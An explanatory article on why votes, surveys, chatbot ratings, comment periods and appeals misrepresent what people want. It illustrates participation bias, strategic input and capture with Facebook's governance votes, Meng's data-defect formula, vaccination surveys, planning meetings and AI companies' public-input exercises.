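# How votes, ratings, comments and appeals fail as records of what people want: low participation, strategic input and capture

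## What explicit preference channels are and where they can fail

An explicit preference channel is any procedure through which people knowingly state what they want. Elections, petitions and public hearings are old examples, and online platforms and AI companies have added rating buttons and feedback forms. The company, agency or community that runs a channel and acts on its results is its operator. Operators tend to treat the results as a record of what people want, but that record is often poor. Few people take part, some of them answer tactically or under false names, and an organised group or the operator can take control of what effect the answers have.

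Six kinds of channel are in common use:

- A vote. Residents of a New England town gather, vote on the town's business, and their decision becomes policy. The political scientist Archon Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, treats this as the classic case of direct public authority.
- A survey. The operator picks both the people and the questions, as Anthropic did when it polled about 1,000 US adults on principles for its AI model.
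- A rating button, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer.
- A comment period. A US agency publishes a draft regulation and accepts written comments from anyone until a deadline.
- A complaint or appeal. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives users at least six months to contest a platform's decision, for instance one that stops them earning money from their posts.
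- A right to propose a rule change. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose amendments to the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

### Asking people and watching them

The alternative to asking people what they want is behavioural inference, which means estimating it from what they do. This takes few resources and covers people who would never fill in a form, so explicit channels are justified only if they provide information that observing behaviour cannot.

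Explicit channels let people give reasons that their behavior doesn't reveal. Fung borrows John Dewey's image of the man who wears the shoe and knows better than the shoemaker where it pinches. A shoemaker who only watches can see that a customer limps or stops buying, but not where the leather rubs. Channels also let people object. Someone who keeps using a service because there is no other looks, from the outside, exactly like someone who is content with it, and only a channel can distinguish them. Having a say also matters apart from the information it yields. Fung calls a policy legitimate when citizens have good reasons to support or obey it, and people who know that the operator asked them, and can check what it did with the answer, may have such a reason even when they lost. Finally, some preferences form only when people are asked. In deliberative polls, randomly chosen citizens read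 briefing papers and argue with one another before they answer, which can produce views that no record of past conduct contains.

The most developed form of behavioural inference is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation, and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method assumes that people were pursuing some reward, perhaps with errors, and computes which reward function would best explain what they did. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies this method to real trips, treating road segments as situations and turns as actions, to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It reports that the share of car journeys on which the predicted route exactly matched the real one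 rose from about 43% to about 50%, without Google having to question any drivers. The method's central weakness is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. A driver who always takes the river road may love the view or hate the traffic lights on the other road. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the identification problem. It matters when circumstances change, because the two explanations would predict different routes if the lights were removed.

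Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, starts from an explicit question instead. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the format by the inconsistency of direct scores, and the rest of the method by cost, since nobody can afford to have people judge every output. A second model, the reward model, therefore learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each output *y* a score *r(y)*, and in the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers *y* to *z* is

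1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output about a 73% chance. Training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists positive-or-negative ratings as another possible input besides comparisons, so clicks on a thumbs button can be used in the same kind of training.

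RLHF is an explicit channel in that raters know they are giving a judgment, but it also relies on inference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model must extend those judgments to responses nobody rated, prompts nobody tried and people nobody asked. The model can reproduce the faults of a bad survey and add errors of inference.

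### One comment, five stages

Suppose an agency proposes to close a stretch of coast to small boats, and a fisherman who works there wants to object. Whether his objection affects the decision depends on five stages: who may speak, who does speak, what they say, how the agency counts it, and who decides what follows. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises much the same questions about AI: who the stakeholders are, which humans should give feedback, and how developers should collect and weigh it.

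Channels differ in who may speak. The comment period is open to everyone, including the fisherman, and Fung finds that most public participation works this way. The other methods he lists are targeted recruitment of groups that seldom turn up, random selection, unpaid volunteers who speak for people like themselves, and paid representatives of organised interests. RLHF is far more closed. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) found that the raters are typically crowd-workers or contractors, and that most documentation gives no further detail on recruitment or demographics. Rules that are too strict shut out people who must live with the decision, while rules that are too loose invite Sybil attacks, in which one person might use a script to pose as a hundred fishermen.

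The fisherman may never hear of the proposal, while a trade association with paid staff almost certainly will. Participation bias is the error that results when people who take part differ, on the question asked, from those who don't. Low turnout alone does not cause it. If 5% of boat owners comment and they think like the other 95%, the agency gets a less precise estimate but not a biased one. If 80% of that 5% oppose the closure and only 40% of the other owners do, then 42% of all owners oppose it, and the comments show nearly double that share.

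Fung reports that participation usually slants towards the wealthy, the educated and people with special interests or strong views, but that the slant can reverse. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, where open assemblies set priorities for the city's capital budget, people on lower incomes were more likely to take part, because the money went to sewers, water and housing. Neighbourhood police meetings in Chicago drew more residents from poor areas than from rich ones for a similar reason. The direction of the bias varies with the subject, so an operator cannot assume it.

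Suppose a fisherman could live with a fishing closure in the spawning season. He expects the agency to split the difference between the two sides, so he writes that any closure would ruin him. This is strategic input, an answer chosen for its effect on the result rather than its truth. It need not be malicious, and for the fisherman it is sensible. Sincere answers can also lose their content because the form has no room for it. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether a response was false, rude or too long. Suresh and colleagues make a related complaint about RLHF, where raters have only one way to give input, usually ranking two outputs, and the development team has already set the goals.

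Channels differ in how their operators count input. US agencies do not count comments as votes. In *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns the public that the process is not a vote and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. Other channels do count input, sometimes by a rule nobody chose. Halpern and colleagues show that when raters disagree, fitting a single reward model amounts to an election. Under ideal conditions (unlimited comparisons, and a model free to give every response any score), the reward model ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. This voting rule gives each option points for every option ranked below it and picks the one with the highest total.

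Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last, A averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points per rater and B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. B wins, although a clear majority prefers A. The Borda count favours options that few people place last, which some will call a sensible compromise and others a bias towards the bland. If the developer first cleans the data by replacing each split judgment with the majority's choice, a step that Halpern and colleagues report in many prominent systems, A wins instead, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

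Flooding, which also does its damage at the counting stage, means sending so much input that it distorts the count or exhausts the people who must read it. Even when the operator reads the input instead of tallying it, as an agency should, the fisherman's page about currents and spawning grounds is hard to find among forty thousand copies of the same letter. Identity checks would not stop a flood, because the senders may all be real people with real opinions.

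Fung ranks channels by how much authority they carry, from meetings that only educate attendees, through advice to officials, to joint government and direct power to decide. Most channels carry little authority. OpenAI reports that many changes to the Model Spec came from public feedback, but a group of its own staff approves the final text. Suresh and colleagues conclude that when projects gather public views on rules for AI models, the effect of people's input on the model is "neither guaranteed nor transparent".

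The failure at this last stage is capture, meaning steady control of a rule-making process by a group whose interests differ from those the process should serve. Somebody must make the final decision, so having that power is not a failure in itself. Fung gives the standard reason for capture, which is that concentrated interests, such as those of producers, organise more easily than diffuse ones, such as those of consumers. A company that runs its own channel can also capture it by adopting the proposals that suit it and letting the others lapse. Whoever controls the last stage can usually rewrite the first and decide who may speak next time.

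### Counting, finding out and putting right

How much each of these failures matters depends on why the operator wants the input. The agency may want to know how many boat owners oppose the closure, to learn something about the coast that its staff do not know, or to find out whether it was wrong to refuse one owner an exemption.

Who takes part matters most when responses are counted. Those who answer must resemble those who do not, each person must be counted only once, and the counting rule must give people little to gain from exaggerating. Fung considers random selection the best guarantee of a representative group. People can answer yes or no without giving reasons.

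Finding reasons and problems that nobody had thought of needs almost the opposite. One person is enough, if they can submit a comment and someone competent reads it. According to Brookings' *How to effectively comment on regulations* (2018), the basic premise of comment periods is that an agency's specialists know their field but not how a policy will affect a specific market, activity or person. The safeguards are open entry, free text, and readers with time. Participation bias does less harm here, though it still leaves gaps where whole groups stay silent. A false name doesn't make a sound argument less sound, but "I have fished here for twenty years" is evidence only if it is true, and the NRC encourages commenters to state relevant experience.

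Correcting a decision about one person is different again, and American law has long separated it from making general rules. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a property owner argued that the state owed it a hearing before raising the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by forty percent. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving everyone a direct voice is impractical, and they are protected by their power over those who make the rule. The Court distinguished an earlier Denver case, *Londoner*, in which a board had to decide how much each of a small number of owners should pay for paving a street. Because each owner's share depended on individual circumstances, those owners had a right to a hearing. Correcting this kind of decision doesn't depend on turnout, but the person affected must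 know about the decision, have a way to contest it, and be able to reach someone with the power to reverse it.

A channel can fail at one use and serve another well. A comment file full of form letters is worthless as an opinion poll, but it may contain the one letter that points out an error in the draft. Chicago's police meetings would make a bad referendum, since a few residents did most of the work on most beats, but Fung cites case studies in which those few, with support from the police and community groups, found effective answers to local crime. A good random survey will measure opposition to the closure but miss the spawning grounds, because nobody knew to ask about them. And if fifty users appeal against a platform's decisions and forty of them win, the appeals desk has corrected forty decisions, but nobody can tell from those appeals what other users think of the rule or how many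 people with an equally good case never appealed.

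## Measuring who takes part

Most people who could use a channel never do, and for many of them that is sensible. The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation in 1957. For someone who cares only about the result, a vote is worth casting if

*p* × *B* > *C*,

where *B* is what the voter gains if their side wins, *p* is the chance that this one vote decides the matter, and *C* is the cost of voting in time and trouble. Suppose a change to a website's terms would cost a user $20, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it. The vote is worth two thousandths of a cent, which does not pay for reading the terms. Staying silent on these grounds is known as rational abstention.

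To explain why people vote, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook in 1968 added a term to the model of voting for the satisfaction of doing one's duty or having one's say. That satisfaction, the stakes, and the time and effort required all differ from person to person, so the people who stay silent are seldom representative of everyone. A retired homeowner has free evenings to take part. Someone who is furious about a proposal gets more out of saying so than someone who mildly likes it. Participation bias arises because anger and free time are usually related to what people want.

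### Facebook's three votes

Facebook let its users vote on its rules three times between 2009 and 2012. The results were binding only if 30% of users took part, and turnout never reached 0.5%.

In April 2009 Facebook users voted on whether to adopt new terms of service or keep the old ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*, about 640,000 people voted, or 0.32% of roughly 200 million users, and about three quarters of them preferred the new terms. Facebook waived the turnout threshold and treated the result as valid. The newspaper attributed the low turnout partly to the subject, since the two documents overlapped so much that finding the differences took an hour.

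Facebook's next vote, in June 2012, was on proposed changes that included lifting a 180-day limit on storing information that advertisers had collected about members. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reports that 342,632 of 900 million users voted, a turnout of 0.04%, and that 87% of them chose to keep the existing rules. Facebook announced within hours that the changes were in effect. It said it had given extensive notice in news feeds and advertisements, but some users complained that most members never knew of the vote. Silicon Republic was surprised that the company had not used email.

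In December 2012 Facebook users voted on whether to keep their right to vote. Under the existing system, any proposal that drew 7,000 comments went to a ballot. Facebook proposed ending this because, it said, the system rewarded "the quantity of comments over their quality", and the proposal itself drew enough comments to trigger a ballot. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) reports that the package also let Facebook mix its data with that of affiliates such as Instagram and loosened the limits on who could send a user private messages. This time Facebook did email users about the vote. *Our Site Governance Vote*, by Elliot Schrage, its vice-president for communications and public policy, reports that 668,872 people voted in seven days and that 589,141 of them, or 88%, chose to keep the existing rules. Turnout had nearly doubled since June but was still only 0.07% of a billion users,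 far below the threshold of about 300 million voters. Facebook adopted the changes and ended the votes.

The threshold in effect counted every user who didn't vote as content with whatever Facebook proposed. It also gave supporters of a change no reason to vote, since not voting served them at least as well, while opponents had to vote in the hundreds of millions. Facebook was right that the 0.07% of users who voted could not stand in for the rest, but by the same reasoning it had no evidence that the rest wanted the changes. The December count proves only that between 0.06% and 99.99% of users preferred the old rules.

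### What a self-selected count is worth

To say anything narrower, one needs some idea of how voters differed from non-voters. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between the average answer of those who respond and the average of the whole population is exactly

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the share of the population who answer, and *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion. On a yes-or-no question where a share *q* would say yes, *σ* equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is at most 0.5. The correlation across the whole population between whether people answer and the answer they would give is *ρ*. It is zero when those who answer think like those who do not, and positive when people who would say yes are more likely to respond.

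The formula follows from algebra alone, provided the recorded answers are true. The average among respondents differs from the population average by the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable such as "this person answered" is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the expression above.

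In the coastal closure example, 5% of boat owners commented. Opposition was 80% among commenters and 42% among all owners, so the error is 38 percentage points. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.95/0.05), which is about 4.4, and by *σ*, which is about 0.49, gives a *ρ* of about 0.18.

The same formula gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would be as accurate. A random sample of *m* people has an expected squared error of about *σ*²/*m*. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's error, *ρ*² × ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*², and solving for *m* gives

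effective sample size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*².

The boat owners' comments have an effective sample size of about 1.7. As a poll, they are less accurate than asking two owners picked at random, whether fifty people commented or fifty thousand.

The formula uses the share of the population that answered, not the number of answers. Meng gives the example of an electorate of 230 million with a *ρ* of 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible. Answers from half of that electorate, 115 million people, would be at most as informative as a random sample of 400. Real values can be smaller and still cause large errors. From a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a *ρ* of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were slightly less likely to appear in the data as his supporters. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters,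 some 2.3 million people, are about as informative as a random sample of 400.

For Facebook's December vote, *f* was 0.00067. If *ρ* was also 0.005 in size, the effective sample size is 0.00067 × 40,000, or about 27. The textbook margin of error for 668,872 votes is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would make the result look very precise when it could easily be several points off. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which people become surer of a wrong answer as the amount of data grows.

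Using 0.005, a value from an American election, is a guess. It is also larger than it looks, because *ρ* cannot be large when very few people answer. With Facebook's turnout and evenly divided users, it could be at most 0.026, and only if every voter were on the same side. It is easier to think about how much more likely opponents of the changes were to vote than supporters. The table shows this for a billion users, calculated from the actual count.

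| Opponents' turnout compared with supporters' | Share of all users opposed | *ρ* | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times as high | 80% | 0.005 | 27 |
| 3 times | 71% | 0.010 | 7 |
| 7.4 times | 50% | 0.020 | 2 |
| 10 times | 42% | 0.024 | 1 |

At the assumed *ρ*, a large majority of all users would still have opposed the changes. The majority disappears only if opponents were more than seven times as likely to vote as supporters. That difference is big but not absurd, given that the threshold left supporters with nothing to gain by voting. It is impossible to tell from the ballots whether the difference was that large, because everyone in the file voted and, as Meng points out, *ρ* cannot be estimated from the sample alone. The calculation also assumes that every user had a preference, though many had presumably read neither document.

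The formula squares *ρ*, so halving *ρ* quadruples the effective sample size, while doubling a low turnout with *ρ* fixed only doubles it. Someone designing a channel therefore gains less from reminders that bring in more of the same kind of people than from a smaller effort aimed at those who are missing.

### Large surveys with a known answer

The algebra is certain, but whether *ρ* is large enough to matter in real surveys is an empirical question. Usually nobody can tell, because there is no true figure to compare the survey with. Covid vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues used those counts to check three online surveys from the first half of 2021.

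In 2021, three surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in the United States differed greatly in size and accuracy. Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook ran the largest, which about 250,000 Facebook users answered each week. A Census Bureau survey drew about 75,000 responses per wave, and an Axios-Ipsos poll about 1,000. By mid-May, compared with CDC figures, the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by 14, while the Axios-Ipsos poll was off by 4.2. Bradley and colleagues put the Facebook survey's effective sample size for April at under ten. A random sample of nine people would typically miss by about 17 points on an evenly split question. The CDC figures may have been off by a few points, but not by enough to explain the Facebook and Census errors.

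Facebook had invited its users at random, so most of the error must have come from who uses Facebook, who accepts such an invitation and how accurately they answer. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of home addresses and supplies a tablet and internet access to members who have none at home. It also weights its results by education, race, party and other factors, so that under-represented groups count more heavily. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. Weighting alone does not ensure accuracy, since the Census Bureau weighted by both education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May, presumably because vaccinated people within each group were more willing to respond.

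The pattern also appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares the Indian edition of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, with a designed survey that had a median of 2,700. The average error was 37% for the larger survey and 14% for the smaller one.

The Facebook survey's designers objected to an early version of the American analysis in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accepted that their survey overstated vaccination but argued that they had built it to spot changes and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either use. In nearly every state, its estimates rose and fell closely with the official figures. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on 27 March 2021, close to the survey's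 worst day, and far more people in most other weeks. Bradley and colleagues reply in part that the bias was not steady, since the errors grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise as well as the level.

Both sides have a point, and together they suggest a workable rule that changes in ratings and complaint counts are more informative than their levels. If thumbs-down ratings double in the week after a software update, something has probably gone wrong, even though the level of such ratings is a poor measure of how satisfied users are. But this inference assumes that the same sort of people press the button before and after the update. If the update annoyed one vocal group, or moved the button to a more visible place, the comparison fails too.

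An operator can also copy the CDC comparison on a small scale by adding a question whose true answer it already knows for every user, such as whether they have a paid account. The gap between the answers and the records gives a *ρ* for that question. This can only warn of a problem, because *ρ* differs from one question to the next, and a group can match the population on everything the operator has on file and still want something different.

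### Who speaks at meetings

In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) studied planning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston, where state law requires boards to publish detailed minutes. They collected every public comment from 2015 to 2017 on proposals to build more than one home, and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the voter register. The average speaker was 59, eight years older than other registered voters. Women made up 43% of speakers and 51% of the register. Speakers had voted in about half of past elections, compared with 27% for other registered voters. Party made no difference. In Arlington, the one town where the researchers checked property records, renters were 39% of residents but 22% of speakers. The gap by ethnicity can be larger. Data for Progress' *Neighborhood Defenders and the Capture of Land Use Politics* reports that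 Latinos were 8% of voters in the Massachusetts towns it covers but 1% of commenters.

The speakers' opinions were more skewed than their ages. Of all comments, 63% opposed the project and under 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. The comparison is rough because the referendum came at least five years earlier, and a voter can favour affordable housing in general but dislike a project next door. Still, comments were less favourable than the referendum result in almost every town.

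Einstein and colleagues then found that the skewed mix of speakers did not explain the skewed opinions. Older people and men were more likely to speak, but among those who spoke, neither age nor sex predicted opposition. Opposition seems to have depended instead on who stood to lose. The noise, traffic and lost parking from a new building fall on a few neighbours, while the benefit of slightly cheaper housing is spread over a whole region, including people who do not live there yet. So a board that balanced its speakers by age and sex would probably still have heard mostly opposition.

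Boards do act on what they hear. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, neighbours objected to a plan to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. After three months and two technical studies, the developer came back with a plan for three homes. In Worcester, a developer cut a proposal from 36 homes to 24 and then withdrew it.

This pattern extends beyond Boston and housing. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings held in 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024 and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. About one registered voter in a thousand speaks in a given year. Speakers were four years older than other registered voters and 16 percentage points more likely to be white. That racial gap is far wider than the one between voters and eligible citizens in recent national elections. Most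 speakers spoke more than once, so a count of comments overstates how many people commented. This problem is often worse in complaint files.

Martin and Venugopal follow Downs in treating time, travel and scheduling as barriers to taking part, and the pandemic gave them a chance to test this. Most of the cities they studied let residents speak by video or telephone for a time, and about two thirds of those later stopped, at different dates. Fewer people spoke after remote access ended, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change, apart from some change in age. Making it easier to take part therefore seems to raise *f* without changing *ρ* much. Remote access is worth having for people who could not otherwise attend, but it does not make the speakers representative of the town.

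### Who rates a chatbot

Pressing a thumbs button takes a second, but people rarely do it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. They randomly sampled 372 developers who had made more than ten requests. These developers produced about 36,000 conversation turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%, roughly one rating for every two people over the nine weeks. They had more reason than most users to want their employer's tool improved, so rates may well be lower in consumer products. Meta has reported a rate of 0.1% for reactions, and Tencent has reported 0.16% for dislikes.

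Nam and colleagues think few developers gave ratings because they lacked the motivation to interrupt their work. They also used a language model to look for unprompted signs of feeling in what developers typed next, such as thanks or an irritated correction. It found some in about 8% of turns, thirteen times as many as had ratings. Negative signs outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. That ratio may reflect when people comment more than how well the assistant worked, since a user has to write back when an answer fails but can move on when it succeeds.

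Less is known about which users give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after the chatbot's release. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to write comments, though both links were weak. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the product's performance, and social or ethical concerns were their least common motive. Among the few respondents who had given no feedback, the most common reason was that they did not know they could.

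These results come from early adopters, at a time when about one in seven American adults had tried ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through their own social media accounts, enthusiast forums and a paid survey site, where they screened for people who had given feedback. They state that the sample does not represent ChatGPT users or those who rate it. It therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of users give feedback. The links it suggests between experience and feedback are best read as hypotheses, which a company could quickly test in its own logs by comparing users who rate answers with users who do not.

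### Whether the eager deserve more weight

There is a reasonable case for accepting unequal participation. People who take part usually care more about the decision and often know more about it, so perhaps their views should count for more. Under one person, one vote, a neighbour who would lose all her daylight has the same say as someone across town who has never seen the street. Einstein and colleagues take this argument seriously. They say it is unclear whether there is anything wrong with the most affected people being the most likely to speak, and they note that American cities once let developers build with little regard for the neighbours.

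Turnout is a crude measure of how much people care. By Downs's reasoning, a person speaks when the benefit exceeds the cost, so a small difference in benefit can decide whether someone counts in full or not at all. Suppose a new building would cost each of 100 neighbours $1,000 and save each of 10,000 renters $50, and attending the hearing takes $100 worth of time. Even if everyone who spoke were certain to get their way, only the neighbours would come. The board would hear unanimous opposition to a project whose benefits are five times its costs. Giving more weight to those who care more should have favoured the renters, since together they have more at stake.

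It is reasonable, then, to give more weight to people who are eager to take part when everyone affected hears of the decision and can take part about as easily, and when there is no large group whose members each have too little at stake to bother. A vote among the residents of a cul-de-sac on whether to install speed bumps comes close to meeting these conditions. The Chicago police meetings that Fung described partly met them too, since the neighbourhoods with the worst crime sent the most people. Massachusetts planning hearings meet none of them. Towns send notices to the owners of nearby property, so a landlord gets one but the tenants may not, and future residents cannot attend at all.

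Differences in knowledge need different treatment, because a well-informed comment deserves a close reading but extra copies of it add no information. Speakers in the Boston suburbs cited zoning statutes by name, and one engineer disputed a developer's traffic figures in detail. This expertise does not make the engineer's wish for a quiet street count for more than anyone else's. Expertise also depends partly on money. One man in Foxborough commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. Similarly, a chatbot's heaviest users may be the best people to report bugs but poor guides to what confuses beginners.

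An operator that wants strength of feeling to count can ask a random sample of people both what they want and how much the outcome would affect them. Some will exaggerate. But if 70% favour a project and 8% say it would do them serious harm, the operator has both figures and must decide openly how much weight to give the 8%. If it relies on whoever turns up, that weight depends instead on how hard it is to attend.

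## Choosing whom to ask

An operator can draw a random sample of people but cannot make them answer. The response rate for the Pew Research Center's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Choosing whom to ask therefore largely means deciding what to do about people who don't respond, and an operator has six main options.

| Option | Main cost | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open call with reweighting | Records of how big each group is | Within a group, those who answer differ from those who do not |
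| Paid quota sample | A fee for each answer | People who join survey panels differ from others like them |
| Lottery selection | Months of work, plus pay and travel for members | Most people decline the invitation |
| Turnout threshold | Results that do not count | Opponents can win by staying home |
| Compulsory response | Enforcement and resentment | Careless answers |
| Predicted answers | Data about everyone, including people who never agreed to take part | The model learns from those who answered |

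### Reweighting an open call

Reweighting leaves the channel open to everyone and corrects the count afterwards. The operator sorts participants into groups whose sizes it knows and gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups. Suppose the coast in the earlier example has 10,000 boat owners and 500 of them comment. As before, 80% of the commenters oppose the closure, compared with 42% of all owners. The agency knows from its licence records which boats are working boats and which are for leisure.

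| Group | Owners | Commenters | Owners per commenter | Commenters opposed | All owners opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working boats | 2,000 | 300 | 6.7 | 93% | 70% |
| Leisure boats | 8,000 | 200 | 40 | 60% | 35% |
| Total, unweighted | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 80% | 42% |
| Total, weighted | 10,000 | 500 | | 67% | 42% |

The weighted figure is 0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 60%, or 67%. That is better than 80% but still 25 points too high. Weighting corrects the mix of working and leisure owners, but opponents of the closure were more likely to comment in both groups. Counting one leisure owner's comment 40 times means assuming that 39 silent leisure owners agree with it. Uneven weights also reduce precision, so these 500 comments have as much chance variation as 300 equally weighted ones.

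Weighting removes the bias only if participation is unrelated to opinion within each group. The choice of groups therefore matters more than their number. For the Massachusetts planning meetings, grouping people by distance from the building site might have worked better than grouping them by age or sex.

Spending money on the people who said nothing is often more useful. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed sending interviewers to a random subsample of people who had not returned a postal questionnaire. If the agency visited a random 100 of the 9,500 silent owners and found 40 opposed, it would estimate total opposition at 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40%, or 42%, give or take 9 points. Some owners would refuse to talk to the interviewers too, but 20 refusals in 100 would distort the estimate far less than 95 in 100 staying silent.

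### Paid quota samples

With a quota sample, the operator pays a survey company that keeps a panel of people who answer questions for money. The company admits panel members until it has filled each quota, such as one for women under 30. Answers arrive within days and often cost only a few dollars each. Payment attracts people with no strong feelings about the subject, whom open channels mostly miss, but it also attracts software that fills in surveys for the fee. The sample matches the population on the quota traits but may differ from it in other ways. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some of the ten teams it funded to test public input found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI.

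In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited a quota sample of 1,002 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They set quotas for age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not allow one for race. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. An algorithm then split the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, so a statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's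 own constitution, the list of principles it used to train its Claude models.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first showed less social bias than the second and did equally well in language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a new constitution published in January of that year, lists several Claude models as authors.

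The 2023 sample excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, and the quotas could not correct for this. The researchers turned these people away because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but 42% had not, and people who do not use AI tend to see it differently. In a survey by Anthropic (2026), 70% of people who did not use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it daily at work.

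The newer survey covered 51,993 people from the polling company YouGov's online panel, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points, which accounts for chance but not for differences between YouGov's panel members and other Americans of the same age, education and race. The survey measured attitudes, and Anthropic related the findings to its policy proposals but did not announce any change to its models' rules.

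OpenAI linked its 2025 survey more directly to its rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time, though some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Spec.

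The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises what OpenAI did about them:

- It adopted a clarification that political content written for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician, party or topic it concerns.
- It did not adopt a request for more political content tailored to particular people or groups, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of mass individual targeting.
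- It deferred erotica for consenting adults, which a large share supported, until it had done more research and product work. In October 2025 the company said it would allow such content, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported.

The adopted change clarified an existing rule, and allowing erotica already fit OpenAI's stated intentions. OpenAI rejected the request that went against its policy. Its argument was reasonable, since participants had judged single responses and nobody had asked them to weigh the risk of mass manipulation. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to them, so it cannot know whether they would have changed their minds after hearing the objection.

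In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released part of the data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the released set, which has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for a good response, such as that an answer about universal basic income should cite real trials. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could write their own. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. *CoVal* warns that this version often reflects the dominant views in the pool, so anyone looking for minority objections needs the full one.

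An average of about 17 people judged each prompt. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 24 points. Samples that span many countries have the same problem. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, an average of about 16 per country. The full sample may be enough to estimate a worldwide average, but it gives little idea of what people in any one country want.

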